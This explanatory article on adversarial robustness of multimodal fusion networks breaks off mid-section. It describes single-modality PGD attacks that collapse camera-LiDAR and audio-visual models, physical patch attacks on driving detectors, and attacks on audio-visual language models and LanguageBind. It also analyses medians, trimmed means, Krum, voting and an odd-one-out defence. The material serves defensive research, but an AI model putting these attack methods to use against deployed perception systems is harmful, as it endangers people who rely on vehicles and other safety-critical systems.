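# Odd-one-out and consistency-based feature aggregation in multimodal networks

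## Why can one corrupted input defeat a network that has several?

A multimodal network is a neural network that takes in several kinds of data, called modalities, about the same situation. Examples are camera images, sound, text and the distance readings of a LiDAR scanner, which times the echoes of laser pulses. Engineers combine modalities partly because each holds information the others lack and partly because they overlap. If a truck shows up in the camera image, the LiDAR readings and the engine noise, losing one of the three should not matter much. Experiments since 2019 suggest that this redundancy protects very little against tampering unless some part of the network checks the inputs against each other, although designers of self-driving cars commonly count it as a protection.

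A self-driving car coming up behind that truck has a camera, a LiDAR scanner and a microphone. The data from one modality at that moment is called a stream. Each modality has its own sub-network, an encoder, which turns the stream into a list of numbers called an embedding (zᵢ for modality i). A fusion layer then combines the embeddings, and the last layers compute the answer from the result. This arrangement is called mid fusion. Early fusion joins the raw inputs before any separate encoding, while late fusion runs a nearly complete network on each modality and combines only the near-final scores. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most current camera-LiDAR detectors combine features, which is mid fusion.

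### The single-source attacker

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the network fail. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker repeatedly makes the small change that would most increase the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds a fixed size limit, epsilon. This requires the network's weights. In an adaptive white-box attack, the attacker also knows the network's defence and computes the perturbation against the network and defence together. A defence has to withstand this kind of attack, because many defences work only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them.

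Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, work they first presented in 2021, gave the attacker control of exactly one modality. Write x₁ to xₖ for the k streams, f for the network, y for the correct answer and L for the loss. The attack on modality i is then

δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max, over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, of L( f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y )

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the other streams, which stay as they were. In the driving example, the attacker may alter every camera pixel by up to epsilon, while LiDAR and microphone go on delivering correct data. Nothing in the formula hides those clean streams from the attacker, who may use them to choose δ. Averaging the resulting loss over many samples, separately for each i, and comparing it with the loss on clean data shows how much the network depends on its worst-case camera, its worst-case LiDAR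 and so on.

The argument for studying an attacker who corrupts only one input is that separate sensors rarely fail together. This is reasonable for a camera and a microphone, but weaker for two modalities from the same camera.

### Why shared information is not enough

The simplest demonstration needs no deep network at all. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, considered a quantity y that depends on three things: a part a₁ that only source 1 carries, a part a₂ that only source 2 carries, and a part s that both carry. So

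y = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃s.

A linear fusion model receives s twice, once from each source, and gives the first copy weight g₁ and the second weight g₂. On clean data, its predictions are perfect whenever g₁ + g₂ = c₃. The split between g₁ and g₂ does not affect accuracy, so clean data does not push training toward any particular split.

The split between g₁ and g₂ matters a great deal under attack. Suppose that c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 10, so that the prediction depends mainly on s, which both sources share, and that training has ended with g₁ = 0.1 and g₂ = 9.9. Adding 0.5 to every component of source 1 shifts the prediction by 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The same change to source 2 shifts it by 1 × 0.5 + 9.9 × 0.5 = 5.45, about ten times as much. Source 1 still contains a perfect copy of s when source 2 is attacked, but the model gives that copy almost no weight.

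Lopsided weights are not inevitable. Kim and Ghosh note that an ordinary least-squares solution by pseudo-inverse splits the shared weight evenly. To make the balance an explicit goal, they proposed a training loss that looks only at the worst source:

L_MaxSSN = maxᵢ L( y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + nᵢ, …, xₖ) )

Here nᵢ is noise on source i alone, and the abbreviation stands for "maximum single source noise". With the numbers above, the minimum is at g₁ = g₂ = 5, where an error of 0.5 on every component of either source shifts the prediction by 3.0. The even split is not always best. If c₂² ≥ c₁² + c₃², meaning that source 2's private part outweighs everything else combined, the loss is lowest when all of the shared weight is on source 1, because errors in source 2 already do more damage.

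Careful training reduces the worst-case error from 5.45 to 3.0 but no further, because the two sources carry a total weight of 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, so one of them must carry at least 6, and 6 × 0.5 = 3.0. Kim and Ghosh reach the same halving in an appendix on adversarial attacks, which replace the noise with the most damaging perturbation within a size limit. A third source that also carried s would spread the weight further and reduce the error to about 2.2. But the error would still grow in proportion to the perturbation, without limit, because a linear model applies the same weights whether or not its sources agree.

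In the appendix, Kim and Ghosh also conclude that when the private parts are reasonably balanced, ordinary adversarial training, which attacks all sources at once, defends against single-source attacks as well as their own loss does. But in their derivation, every division of the shared weight minimises the all-at-once loss equally well, including 0.1 against 9.9, so the equivalence holds only if training happens to reach a balanced division.

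Training with the maximum-single-source loss partly protected a real detector from noise in one sensor. Kim and Ghosh trained a camera-LiDAR network to find cars in 3D and added Gaussian noise to one sensor at a time. With a fusion layer that averages features, average precision (a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects and false alarms) fell from 72.7 to 41.8 at moderate difficulty when the noise was in the sensor whose corruption did more damage. Training with the loss raised this noisy score to 62.1 but lowered the clean-data score by about six points. The noise was random and not optimised to do harm.

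In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to each modality is the local equivalent of a linear model's fixed weights. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates a modality's vulnerability by multiplying the size of that gradient by the size of the modality's features. When PGD was run on one modality at a time against a multimodal transformer, attacks of the same relative strength did quite different amounts of damage, and on a set of opinion videos the video features were the most vulnerable. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) makes a related theoretical argument that training favours whichever modality separates the classes best on clean data, and that if this modality is also the most fragile, the whole network is fragile too.

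### Three datasets, and what happened on them

Yang and colleagues ran the main experiment on three tasks with three modalities each, so that clean streams always outnumbered the attacked one.

EPIC-Kitchens consists of 39,596 video clips that people filmed from head height while cooking. The network predicts the action as a verb (out of 126) and a noun (out of 331), using video frames, optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves) and sound. KITTI is a driving dataset. The network draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the image, using the RGB frame, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from stereo cameras. CMU-MOSI contains 93 videos of people reviewing films, cut into short segments. The network predicts from text, video and audio whether the speaker is positive or negative, either as a binary choice or on a seven-step scale.

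Two of these sets include an input computed from images: optical flow from the video frames in one, and a stereo depth map from camera images in the other. The experiment perturbs the inputs independently, which an attacker with access to the files can do. A sticker on the back of the truck would probably disturb both the images and the input computed from them.

The networks were ordinary, and their encoders were trained only on clean data. The attack on images, flow and sound used ten steps of PGD. Epsilon was 8/256 of the pixel range on the two video sets, 16/256 for all three KITTI inputs, and 0.8 on the scale of the audio features. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence.

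The first type of network used concatenation fusion, which joins the embeddings end to end before later layers weigh them. On EPIC-Kitchens, its action accuracy dropped from 30.2% to 0.0% whichever modality the attacker chose. On KITTI, average precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 14.3 under an attack on the RGB image, 3.6 under an attack on stereo depth and 1.6 under an attack on LiDAR depth. On CMU-MOSI, binary accuracy fell from 79.8% to 56.9% under an attack on audio, 51.2% on video and 39.5% on text. The text attack changed one word per sentence and pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing.

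The table compares these results with those for mean fusion and for a plain network that never had the attacked modality. All figures are percentages from Yang and colleagues. The CMU-MOSI figures use the seven-step scale, on which guessing gives 14.3%.

| Task and measure | Attacked stream | Concatenation, clean → attacked | Mean fusion, clean → attacked | Other two modalities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
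| EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy | Video frames | 30.2 → 0.0 | 27.6 → 0.0 | 21.9 |
| | Optical flow | 30.2 → 0.0 | 27.6 → 0.0 | 23.8 |
| | Audio | 30.2 → 0.0 | 27.6 → 0.0 | 25.6 |
| KITTI, car average precision | RGB image | 93.5 → 14.3 | 93.6 → 12.6 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 93.5 → 1.6 | 93.6 → 3.2 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 93.5 → 3.6 | 93.6 → 3.1 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, seven-step accuracy | Audio | 49.7 → 21.4 | 46.1 → 20.8 | 49.1 |
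| | Video | 49.7 → 19.8 | 46.1 → 17.0 | 47.8 |
| | Text | 49.7 → 10.0 | 46.1 → 8.9 | 40.3 |

The last column is the strongest evidence of the problem. On KITTI, the network scores 93.2 on cars using only the RGB image and the stereo depth map. Adding a LiDAR stream that an attacker controls lowers the score to 1.6. The two clean streams still contained the information needed for the right answer, and the network would have done far better without the third.

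### Why averaging did not help

In mean fusion, each modality has its own complete network, and the fusion layer averages the networks' outputs. For action recognition and sentiment, these outputs are logits, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to soft voting between the modalities, which suggests that two clean modalities should outweigh a corrupted third.

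One corrupted input can outweigh the others because a logit has no upper limit. Suppose LiDAR scores "truck" 4 points above "empty road", and the microphone scores it 3 points above. If an attacker drives the camera's score to 20 points in favour of "empty road", the average is (4 + 3 − 20) / 3, or about −4.3, and the car keeps driving. A majority vote would have chosen "truck" by two to one. In soft voting, an input with a larger margin has more influence on the result, and PGD can make one input's margin very large.

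Mean fusion was slightly more robust than concatenation. Under attack on EPIC-Kitchens, the correct verb was still among its top five guesses in 48% to 64% of cases, compared with 21% to 25% for concatenation. But with both methods, the top guess under attack was wrong more than 99% of the time.

The stage at which a network combines its inputs also affects its robustness. In a side experiment on UCF-101, another action-recognition dataset, Yang and colleagues treated several frames of one clip as separate inputs and attacked a single frame. With five frames, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% in a network that joined them at the start, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% in one that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs. They explain that early fusion lets the attacked input interfere with the processing of the clean ones. Averaging limited the damage here, where one of five nearly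 identical frames was attacked, but not when one of three different modalities was corrupted.

The attacker does not need full knowledge of the network either. In a transfer test on EPIC-Kitchens, Yang and colleagues computed the perturbation against a single-modality classifier built on the same encoder, without using the fusion layer or the other two streams. Action accuracy still fell to 0.5% or lower with both concatenation and mean fusion. When they perturbed an embedding directly, accuracy also fell to zero, so the weakness does not lie in the encoders alone.

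### How far the result carries

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) published a smaller empirical study of the problem before Yang and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first. Their paper, *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, tests attacks on a network that labels street scenes from a colour camera and a thermal camera. With PGD at a limit of 10 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the network kept 53% of its clean score when the attacker altered only the colour image, 55% when the attacker altered only the thermal image, and 35% when the attacker altered both. At a limit of 40, the figures were 29%, 33% and 27%, so having one clean image helped little.

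*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) proves that there is at least one sample on which an attack on sound or picture alone changes the fused prediction. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but the experiments show that the failure is common.

Physical attacks also work. Cheng and colleagues optimised printable patches against six camera-LiDAR detectors without changing the LiDAR data, even though LiDAR is the more informative sensor for this task. A patch on a target object cut its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. A patch on the road or another part of the background cut mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353, but only for two of the models, and a patch on the road had no effect on at least one other detector. An attacker may not have to falsify a stream's content. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites an attack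 in which a delay of one LiDAR frame reduced a fusion detector's mean average precision by 88.5%.

Results for the large models of the last two years are less uniform. *SoundBreak* (2026) used gradient-based perturbations of the audio alone to degrade the answers of three audio-visual language models whose video and text inputs stayed clean. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested a cruder attack, which inserts misleading words into a clip as speech or visible text. On questions about the picture, speech alone succeeded in 24% of cases against the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and visible text alone in 50%, but neither exceeded 6% against any of three Gemini models. Because this attack uses no gradients, how the Gemini models would fare against PGD remains open. Still, the low rates suggest that the near-total collapse of 2021 should not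 be assumed for every current system.

In the driving example, the LiDAR and microphone still indicate a truck while the camera indicates an empty road. An ordinary fusion layer adds the three together without checking whether they agree. The remedies all compare the modalities and limit the influence of the one that disagrees, using either a fixed rule such as a median or a network trained to identify the odd one out.

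## What do medians, trimmed means and votes do to modality embeddings?

The simplest way to stop one corrupted modality from dominating the fusion layer is a fixed rule that limits each input's influence. Suppose two clean modalities output 1.0 and 1.2, and an attacker makes a third output 100. The mean is 34.1, but the median is 1.2 and would stay there if the attacker raised the 100 to 1,000,000.

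Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to bad inputs by its breakdown point, the largest share of arbitrarily corrupted inputs it tolerates before an attacker can move its output arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. The median of three numbers tolerates one corrupted number, a third of its inputs, and this share approaches a half as the number of inputs grows. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes classical robust statistics as looking for methods that withstand many bad inputs without producing infinite results, but a finite result can still be wrong.

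### Why reweighting the average does not help

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no fixed weighted sum can tolerate even one bad input. They studied distributed training, in which many computers (workers) each compute a proposed update to a model and a server combines the proposals. Some workers may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything.

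The proof takes one line. Let the server output λ₁z₁ + … + λₖzₖ, with no weight equal to zero, and let the attacker control zₖ and want the output U. The attacker sends

zₖ = (U − λ₁z₁ − … − λₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁) / λₖ

and the output is exactly U. With equal weights and clean values of 1.0 and 1.2, an attacker who wants a mean of 50 sends 147.8. Concatenation followed by a linear layer is also a weighted sum, with a matrix of weights for each modality, so it has the same weakness wherever the attacked modality's matrix can reach the output that the attacker wants.

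A limit on the size of the perturbation gives a weighted sum some protection. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, calculated how much for late fusion of two modalities. Let ξᵢ be modality i's margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, and let τᵢ be the fastest rate at which that margin can change as the input changes. With fusion weights w₁ and w₂, any perturbation that overturns a correct answer has a length of at least

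(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √( (w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)² ).

The guarantee is of little use when small changes to an input can change the margin a lot. Mean fusion's collapse in the 2021 experiment suggests that this happened there. Gong and colleagues tested their training method with random noise and blanked-out text, not with attacks.

### Five rules that limit each input's influence

The following rules assume k embeddings of equal length, with zᵢⱼ for coordinate j of modality i's embedding.

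**The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value separately in each coordinate:

mⱼ = median(z₁ⱼ, …, zₖⱼ)

The median of k values is the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if k is even. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the median to combine gradients from worker machines.

**The trimmed mean**, which Yin and colleagues also analysed, drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining k − 2b. It tolerates b corrupted inputs because any corrupted value that remains after trimming lies between two clean ones. At most b − 1 of the other values are corrupted, so the b values dropped from each end include at least one clean value.

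**The geometric median** treats each embedding as a single point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

g = arg min over u of ‖u − z₁‖ + … + ‖u − zₖ‖

The geometric median g minimizes the sum of its distances to the embeddings, whereas minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean. Without the squares, every embedding pulls on g with the same strength, however far away it is. This makes g a weighted average of the embeddings, with weights inversely proportional to their distances from g, so outliers count for less without any training. The geometric median's breakdown point is 0.5, the best possible, as *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* (2025) notes.

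**Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the k embeddings and discards the others. It scores each embedding by the sum of its squared distances to its k − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of corrupted inputs the designer wants to tolerate, and selects the one with the lowest score. Using only near neighbours matters once there are two corrupted inputs. If the score included all distances, one corrupted embedding could be far enough away to shift the group's mean, and another placed at the new mean could then get the lowest score.

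**The plurality vote** works on class labels. Each modality has its own complete classifier, and the label with the most votes wins. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a study of backdoors in face recognition, describes majority voting across modalities as a widely used fusion strategy that is resilient to adversarial influence.

The term "majority vote" is also used for a weighted sum of scores. *Majority Vote of Diverse Classifiers for Late Fusion* (Morvant, Habrard and Ayache, 2014) adds up real-valued scores with learned weights and takes the sign of the total, so one extreme score can decide the result, as in mean fusion.

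Similar rules existed earlier outside machine learning. Yin and colleagues trace theirs to outlier-robust statistics, particularly the median of means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. They cite versions from as early as 1983. Engineers have also studied fault-tolerant sensor fusion, which combines readings when some of the sensors may be faulty. Keith Marzullo contributed to that work in 1990.

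### With two or three modalities, most of the rules coincide

A multimodal network usually has two to four modalities, whereas distributed training can involve thousands of workers. With so few inputs to combine, several of the aggregation rules become identical or stop working.

| Rule | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Smallest k that guarantees a bounded output with one corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
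| Coordinate-wise median | Equals the mean | Middle value | Average of the two middle values | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | Nothing left to average | Equals the median | Equals the median | 3 |
| Geometric median | Any point between the two | Works | Works | 3 |
| Krum with f = 1 | Undefined | Undefined | Defined, but without the guarantee | 5 |
| Plurality vote | Tie whenever the votes differ | Two votes beat one | Three votes beat one | 3, if all clean votes agree |

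The column for two modalities covers the camera-LiDAR detectors that dominate driving research. For these detectors, the median equals the mean. A designer who wants to use any of these rules must first add a third modality that can be used for the same task as the other two.

With a fourth modality, the median still tolerates only one corrupted value. If an attacker makes two of the four values very large, the smaller of those two becomes one of the two middle values and raises the median. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compared the median and the trimmed mean on four clients, which are separate sites training a shared model, and got nearly identical results because the two rules compute the same statistic for four values.

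The same paper distinguishes two conditions for Krum. Computing the score requires at least one neighbour, so k − f − 2 must be at least 1, which means k ≥ 4 when f = 1. The guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues requires k ≥ 2f + 3, or at least five inputs when one is corrupted. None of the three tasks in the 2021 experiment has five modalities. Blanchard and colleagues note that a cruder rule, which picks the vector closest to all the others, tolerates a single bad vector. A three-modality network could use this rule against an attacker who corrupts only one source.

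### The attacker can still choose any value between the clean ones

The example with 1.0 and 1.2 makes the median look better than it is because the clean values nearly agree. Suppose the clean values are 1 and 3 instead. If the attacker reports 1.4 or 2.9, the median equals that report, and any report of 3 or more gives a median of 3. The attacker can place the output anywhere between the clean values, but not outside them.

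The spread of the clean values therefore limits how far an attacker can move the output. With three embeddings, one of them corrupted, the coordinate-wise median lies between the two clean values in every coordinate, so its distance from the midpoint of the two clean embeddings is at most half the distance between them. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a more general bound. It shows that trimmed mean, Krum, geometric median and coordinate-wise median all satisfy one definition of robustness, which requires the output's squared distance from the average of the clean inputs to be at most a constant times the variance of those inputs.

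Small disagreements add up in long embeddings. Suppose two clean embeddings of length 1 have 512 coordinates and differ by 0.05 in each. The attacker can shift the median from the midpoint by only 0.025 per coordinate, but doing so in all 512 produces a total shift of about 0.57, more than half the length of a clean embedding. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes this weakness in federated learning, where separate organisations train a shared model. The problem gets worse when honest participants already differ from each other. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, without stronger assumptions about the data, the error of coordinate-wise rules grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Better estimators avoid that growth.

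Rules that select or weigh whole embeddings can also output the attacker's embedding. The cruder rule related to Krum does so whenever the attacker's embedding is no farther from either clean embedding than the clean embeddings are from each other. The geometric median of the three does so if the directions from the attacker's embedding to the two clean ones are at least 120 degrees apart, which includes every position on the line segment between them.

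A median can also cause errors when nobody attacks, because it ignores how strong the outer values are, and sometimes the outlier is the only informative modality. In a sentiment task, suppose the text gives a margin of +5 for the correct label, while the video gives −0.3 and the audio −0.2 because the speaker's face and voice reveal little. The mean is +1.5, which gives the correct label, but the median is −0.2, which gives the wrong one. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* makes a similar point about training, where the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum can all miss the right solution on skewed data even if every worker is honest. One of its examples is a distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26.

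### The embeddings must share a coordinate system

The examples so far have assumed that the numbers are comparable. They are in distributed training, where every worker estimates the same gradient and coordinate 17 refers to the same parameter on every machine. Separately trained encoders don't share coordinates in this way. Coordinate 17 might respond to vertical edges in a camera embedding and to low frequencies in a microphone embedding, so the median of those two values and a LiDAR coordinate has no meaning. The embeddings may also differ in length.

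The coordinate-wise median depends on the arbitrary order of each encoder's coordinates. Reordering one encoder's coordinates, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves a concatenation network's function unchanged but changes the median. *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* addresses a similar ambiguity, since each participant can recover its components only up to order and sign. It matches the components before taking the geometric median.

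Three unit vectors at right angles to each other show what happens without alignment:

z₁ = (1, 0, 0), z₂ = (0, 1, 0), z₃ = (0, 0, 1)

Suppose three modalities produce the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has one 1 and two 0s, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which loses all the information. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which by symmetry equals the mean, so it has no advantage over averaging here. Similar cases can arise in practice because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers but useless, and taking the coordinate-wise median of unaligned embeddings comes close to doing the same.

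If an attacker takes over z₃, they can move the coordinate-wise median to any point in the square with opposite corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), because the clean values in each of the first two coordinates are 0 and 1.

Each coordinate in the output of a complete unimodal classifier stands for the same class in every modality, but the scales can still differ, and that alone can defeat the median. In the truck example, with the camera under attack, the LiDAR classifier might give "truck" a score of 10 and "empty road" a score of 6, while the microphone classifier gives them 2 and −1. Both clean classifiers score "truck" higher, by margins of 4 and 3. The attacker makes the camera classifier give −100 to "truck" and 100 to "empty road". The median score is then 2 for "truck" and 6 for "empty road", so the car keeps driving even though two of its three classifiers were right.

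The classifiers' scores have no common zero point, because adding a constant to all of one classifier's scores doesn't change its answer. Converting the scores to probabilities before taking the median solves the problem when there are two classes, but not always when there are more. If one clean classifier gives "truck" 0.30 and "van" 0.25, and the other gives them 0.50 and 0.45, the attacker can still produce medians of 0.30 for "truck" and 0.45 for "van".

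Shared-space encoders such as LanguageBind come nearer to meeting the requirement, because they are trained to place an image, a sound and a caption of the same event close together. This makes a median across modalities meaningful, but alignment alone does not protect the encoders from attack. *RLBind* (2025) attacked LanguageBind using a variant of PGD, with perturbations limited to 4/255 of the pixel range. Accuracy fell from 74.07% to 2.84% on images and from 42.74% to 0.13% on video. An attacked embedding can end up far from where it should be, so a robust rule would have to rely on the clean embeddings being close together.

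Aligned outputs may also contain less evidence about which modality has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues trained a network to identify the attacked modality, and on all three of their tasks it did worse with class scores or bounding boxes than with the unaligned embeddings, which a fixed rule cannot use.

### What a vote guarantees when one voter is hostile

A vote over labels avoids the problem of scale. If an attacker controls the vote of one of three modalities, the result is guaranteed to be correct only when both clean classifiers are right, because they then win by two votes to one. If only one is right, the attacker can vote with the other and make the wrong label win. If neither is right, the correct label cannot get a majority.

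The supplement to the 2021 experiment reports the accuracy of each modality's classifier, from which we can roughly estimate how often two classifiers are both right. On the binary version of CMU-MOSI, the sentiment task, accuracy is 75.2% for text, 69.1% for video and 59.3% for audio. If the attacker controls audio and the text and video classifiers err independently, both are right in about 52% of cases (0.752 × 0.691). On EPIC-Kitchens, where the classifiers recognise cooking actions, accuracy is only 18.7% for video frames, 19.0% for optical flow and 12.1% for audio. Under the same independence assumption, even the two most accurate classifiers are both right in less than 4% of cases.

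These are illustrations, because the 2021 experiment did not include a vote over labels and the classifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent. The table therefore also gives the range that the individual accuracies allow, from the least possible overlap in errors to the most. Yang and colleagues measured the values in the last two columns. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Attacked stream | Vote, if clean errors are independent | Vote, possible range | Concatenation under attack | Other two modalities only |
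|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, binary | Audio | 52.0 | 44.3–69.1 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 44.6 | 34.6–59.3 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 41.0 | 28.4–59.3 | 39.5 | 69.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, actions | Video frames | 2.3 | 0–12.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| | Optical flow | 2.3 | 0–12.1 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| | Audio | 3.6 | 0–18.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 |

The conditions for voting and concatenation are not quite equal, because the calculation gives the attacker complete control of one vote, while the experiment limited the size of the perturbation. Still, the vote's guaranteed accuracy is poor. It can never exceed the accuracy of the weaker of the two clean classifiers, and in every row it is lower than the accuracy of a network that uses only the two clean modalities. Such a network can combine partial evidence from the sound and the picture, but a vote uses only the single label each classifier produces.

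On clean data, voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. The method in *From Detection to Correction* assumes independent or uncorrelated errors, and the method of Morvant and colleagues favours voters that are as uncorrelated as possible. But with one hostile voter out of three, the vote is guaranteed to be correct only when both clean voters are right on the same sample, so for given accuracies the guarantee is stronger if their mistakes coincide.

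Voting can also lose accuracy on clean data. Under the same assumption of independence, a three-way vote on CMU-MOSI would be right about 76% of the time, barely better than text alone and below the 79.8% that Yang and colleagues measured for concatenation.

A vote withstands a hostile member better when it has more voters or more accurate ones. If every clean classifier is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a three-way vote with one hostile member is right at least 64% of the time. A five-way vote with one hostile member is right at least 82% of the time, because only three of the four clean votes need to be correct. A three-way vote might do well on KITTI, the driving task, because each modality detects cars almost as well alone as all three do together. Average precision is 92.9 for the RGB image, 87.0 for LiDAR depth and 88.3 for stereo depth, against 93.5 for the combination.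 Average precision is not an accuracy, so these figures can't be multiplied to predict how well a vote would do, and a detector would have to match boxes across modalities before counting votes.

### How many corrupted sources can any rule handle?

Some limits apply to every aggregation rule. Suppose the k sources are fully redundant, meaning each one alone would reveal the truth, and an attacker controls s of them.

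To correct the error, the number of sources k must exceed 2s. If k = 2s, the attacker can make s sources agree on a false answer while the s clean ones agree on the true answer. The same outputs could occur if the other half were corrupted instead, so no rule can determine which half is correct. With k > 2s, the clean sources form a majority.

An attack on s sources can be detected if there are more than s sources in total, because one clean source is enough to contradict the others. An attacker who controls all k sources can make them all report the same false value. In 2014, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied similar limits for control systems with attacked sensors.

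With three fully redundant modalities, a network can therefore correct one corrupted stream or detect two. With two, it can detect one corrupted stream but cannot identify it from the disagreement alone. A car with only a camera and a LiDAR scanner could brake when they disagree about the truck, but it would need other evidence to determine which one is wrong.

Real modalities are not fully redundant, which makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the camera shows an empty road, the LiDAR shows a truck, and the microphone picks up a rumble that could be a truck or the wind. The rumble is consistent with an attack on either the camera or the LiDAR, so we can't tell from the three streams whether there is a truck. To correct one arbitrarily corrupted stream out of three in every case, each modality must be able to determine the answer on its own. In general, correcting s corrupted streams out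 of k requires every group of k − 2s modalities to be able to determine the answer.

KITTI nearly satisfies this condition for cars, but EPIC-Kitchens is far from satisfying it. However, the limit assumes an attacker who can give a stream any content. An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly may be unable to produce a convincing false scene, and the resulting embedding may be recognisably distorted. A learned fusion layer can use that evidence, but a median or a vote cannot.

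### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a median, trimmed mean or label vote across modality embeddings or outputs against an attacker who controls one modality. Yang and colleagues tested mean fusion but not a median or trimmed mean, although their mean-fusion networks had a complete classifier for each modality, so they could have replaced the average with a median without retraining.

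Several recent defences come close. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) defends ImageBind, another shared-space model, by using a generative model to draw ten reconstructions of an attacked input and seeking a consensus among them, but all ten come from the same modality. *MMCert* (2024) gives a provable guarantee for multimodal models, but only against an attacker who changes, adds or deletes a limited number of basic elements in each modality, not one who can rewrite a whole stream. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the geometric median to combine scores from a panel of language models acting as judges. In one experiment with 30% of the scores corrupted, the mean moved past the midpoint between the true score and the corrupted ones, while the geometric median stayed close to the true score. However, the judges all score on the same scale, and modality embeddings lack a common scale.

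Most of the evidence for these rules comes from distributed and federated learning, and it does not transfer directly. Yin and colleagues showed that with m machines, n data points on each and a corrupted share α, the error of the best possible method is of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The first term, the attacker's contribution, shrinks as n grows because honest machines with more data agree more closely. A camera and a microphone each produce one embedding per moment, and the gap between those embeddings reflects what the sensors can perceive, so more samples of the same kind will not close it. The relevant comparison from federated learning is with participants whose data differ, where the results are less encouraging. *SpectralKrum* reports that a version of Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across attacks, worse than the coordinate-wise median.

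In the missing experiment, PGD alone may make the network look safer than it is. PGD follows the gradient, and a median of three passes a gradient only to the middle value in each coordinate. Once the attacked value lies outside the range of the clean ones, small changes to it don't affect the output, so PGD may stall. A fair test would also search directly for perturbations that keep the attacked embedding's values between the clean ones, where changing them changes the median.

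## How does an odd-one-out network find and exclude the disagreeing modality?

A median can only compare numbers that mean the same thing in every modality, but a trained classifier can take in a camera embedding and a LiDAR embedding of different lengths and learn from examples which combinations normally occur together. Yang and colleagues built their 2021 defence around such a classifier, the odd-one-out network. It reads the embeddings of all k modalities and outputs k + 1 probabilities, one for each modality being the inconsistent one and one for no modality being inconsistent. A modified fusion layer uses these probabilities to set how much each modality contributes to the answer.

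### The idea came from shuffled video clips

In *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning With Odd-One-Out Networks*, Fernando, Bilen and colleagues (2016) trained video networks on odd-one-out questions. Each question normally contains six short clips from one video. Five have their frames in the right order, and one, at a random position, has them shuffled. The network has to pick the shuffled clip. The program that shuffles the frames also records which clip it shuffled, so the training needs no human labels.

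The task is hard. Fernando and colleagues' network picked the right clip in 29.6% of six-clip questions, where guessing gives 16.7%, and in 73.0% of two-clip questions, where guessing gives 50%. The low accuracy mattered little to them because they wanted the features the network learned, and they later retrained it for action recognition. Accuracy matters more to Yang and colleagues, who need their network to identify the odd one out.

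They also had to add "none" as an answer, because a car's sensors usually all work, whereas a set of clips always contained one odd clip. The odd element became a stream under attack. The biggest change is that the elements are now of different kinds. Fernando and colleagues could run every clip through the same encoder weights, so it made sense to subtract one clip's features from another's, and their default design gives the classifier the sum of all pairwise differences. Joining the features end to end instead gave higher accuracy on the odd-one-out questions (33.6% against 29.6%). Subtracting a microphone embedding from a camera embedding makes no sense, so an odd-one-out network for sensors has to take in the embeddings side by side and learn how they relate.

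### From embeddings to a fused output

The defence starts from an ordinary multimodal network that its designers have already trained on clean data. It has an encoder gᵢ for each modality and a fusion subnetwork h, which contains everything after the encoders:

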